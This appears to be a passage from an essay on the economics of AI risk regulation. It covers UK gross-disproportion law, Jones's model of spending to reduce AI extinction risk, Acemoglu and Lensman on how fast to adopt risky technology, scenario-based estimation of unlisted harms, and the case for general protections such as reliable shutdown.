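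British safety law requires more protection than the break-even formula does, because employers must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble involved become grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an unsupported section of roadway collapsed.

In terms of the formula, the employer owes the protection unless its cost is more than g times the expected saving, where g is greater than 1. The break-even probability falls to

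C / (geL)

In the original example, it falls from 0.2% to about 0.07% if g is 3, and to 0.02% if g is 10. The law doesn't set a value for g. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested about 2 for low risks and up to 10 for high ones.

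The test also puts the burden of proof on the employer, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy put it on the company until the 2026 revision. Under such a test, an AI developer that wanted to leave out a safeguard would have to show what the safeguard costs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published much about the costs of its safeguards.

Some costs of protection are hard to see because they come from inventions that are never made. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. If AI rules had a similar effect, C would include the value of the lost inventions as well as what companies spend on compliance.

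### How much to spend against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same quantities to extinction by AI. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the US produces per person in a year. Jones built a model to work out how much of that amount it would make sense to spend.

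In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives after ten years. The baseline chance of extinction is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. In the baseline, people place no value on future generations.

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Chance of extinction that remains |
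|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The chance starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value a future population the size of today's | 29.5% | 0.56% |

For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is more than $4 trillion a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

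Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but it was zero in a third. By Jones's approximation, the expected benefit of the first dollar in the baseline is three times its cost, so the break-even chance of extinction is about 0.33%, and someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should spend nothing. The accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38%, just above break-even, but their estimate covered the period to 2100 instead of a single decade.

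The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how effective spending would be. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a trillion dollars removes, so Jones tried almost every possible value. The results are a good reason to measure this, but they are much weaker evidence that a government could usefully spend 8% of GDP on AI safety next year.

Jones also assumes that AI development will go ahead. In earlier work, *'The AI Dilemma'*, he modelled whether it should if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. A forum post extending his model includes economic growth from other sources and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people would give up less by holding back on AI.

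### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies the speed of adoption instead of spending. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, half of the sectors using it by then will be unable to switch back.

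The model starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if there is going to be one, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster gives society some evidence that none is coming. The chance that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring it into every sector. If it improves by 3.8%, the plan takes almost 60. By the paper's formula, about 78% of sectors should have adopted the new technology after 40 years in the slower case, but only about 30% in the faster case.

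In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay matters relatively little. The size of this effect depends on how close the growth rate is to the model's 4% discount rate. A permanent loss counts about seven times as heavily at 3.8% growth as at 2.6%.

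Reversibility matters even more. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, there would be no reason to wait, and all could adopt the new technology almost at once.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each affected sector. If the damage were smaller than the benefits, faster improvement in the technology would justify faster adoption. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If early use taught people how to avoid harm, it could make sense to try the technology in a few sectors first.

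In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use according to the harm it could do in each sector, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Both policies require a regulator to know roughly where the damage would occur.

### Harms that nobody has listed

All these calculations need a list of things that could go wrong. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, argues that AI presents a deeper problem than Knightian uncertainty, because people can't even list all the outcomes. An estimate based only on past events gives no weight to kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet.

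Carpenter and colleagues take their remedy from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the south-west at 5 to 10 miles an hour. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write similarly detailed scenarios for AI, and that a separate group of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Both groups would repeat the process regularly, so that more possible disasters would have an estimate before they happened.

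The simplest version of their model multiplies how often a kind of disaster happens by its average cost. If it happens once in 50 years and costs $20 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year. Every new scenario adds to the total, so imaginative writers could make AI look more dangerous just by writing more of them. Independent underwriters offer some protection against this, since they can give an implausible story a very low probability. They also have to avoid counting the same disaster twice when two stories overlap.

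This process can't show how many disasters remain unimagined. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rough method for a similar problem. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the share of past observations that were the only one of their kind. If a database holds 200 AI incidents and 30 of them are unlike any other, the next incident has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. But the method assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, which is doubtful when the models keep changing, and it doesn't estimate how severe a new kind of incident would be.

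Phillips-Robins shares the view that every choice, even doing nothing, implies some probability. For unlisted harms, it may be easier to use the break-even formula in reverse, by calculating how likely they would have to be and then asking whether that is believable.

This can favour general protections, such as a reliable way to shut systems down, over protections against one particular disaster. Suppose each protection costs 1 and any disaster would cost 1,000. The specific protection halves a 0.05% chance of disaster, so it saves 0.25 on average and isn't worth its cost. The general one cuts the chance of every disaster by a tenth, including disasters nobody has listed. If the combined chance of all disasters is 2%, it saves 2 on average, and it is worth buying whenever that chance is above 1%.
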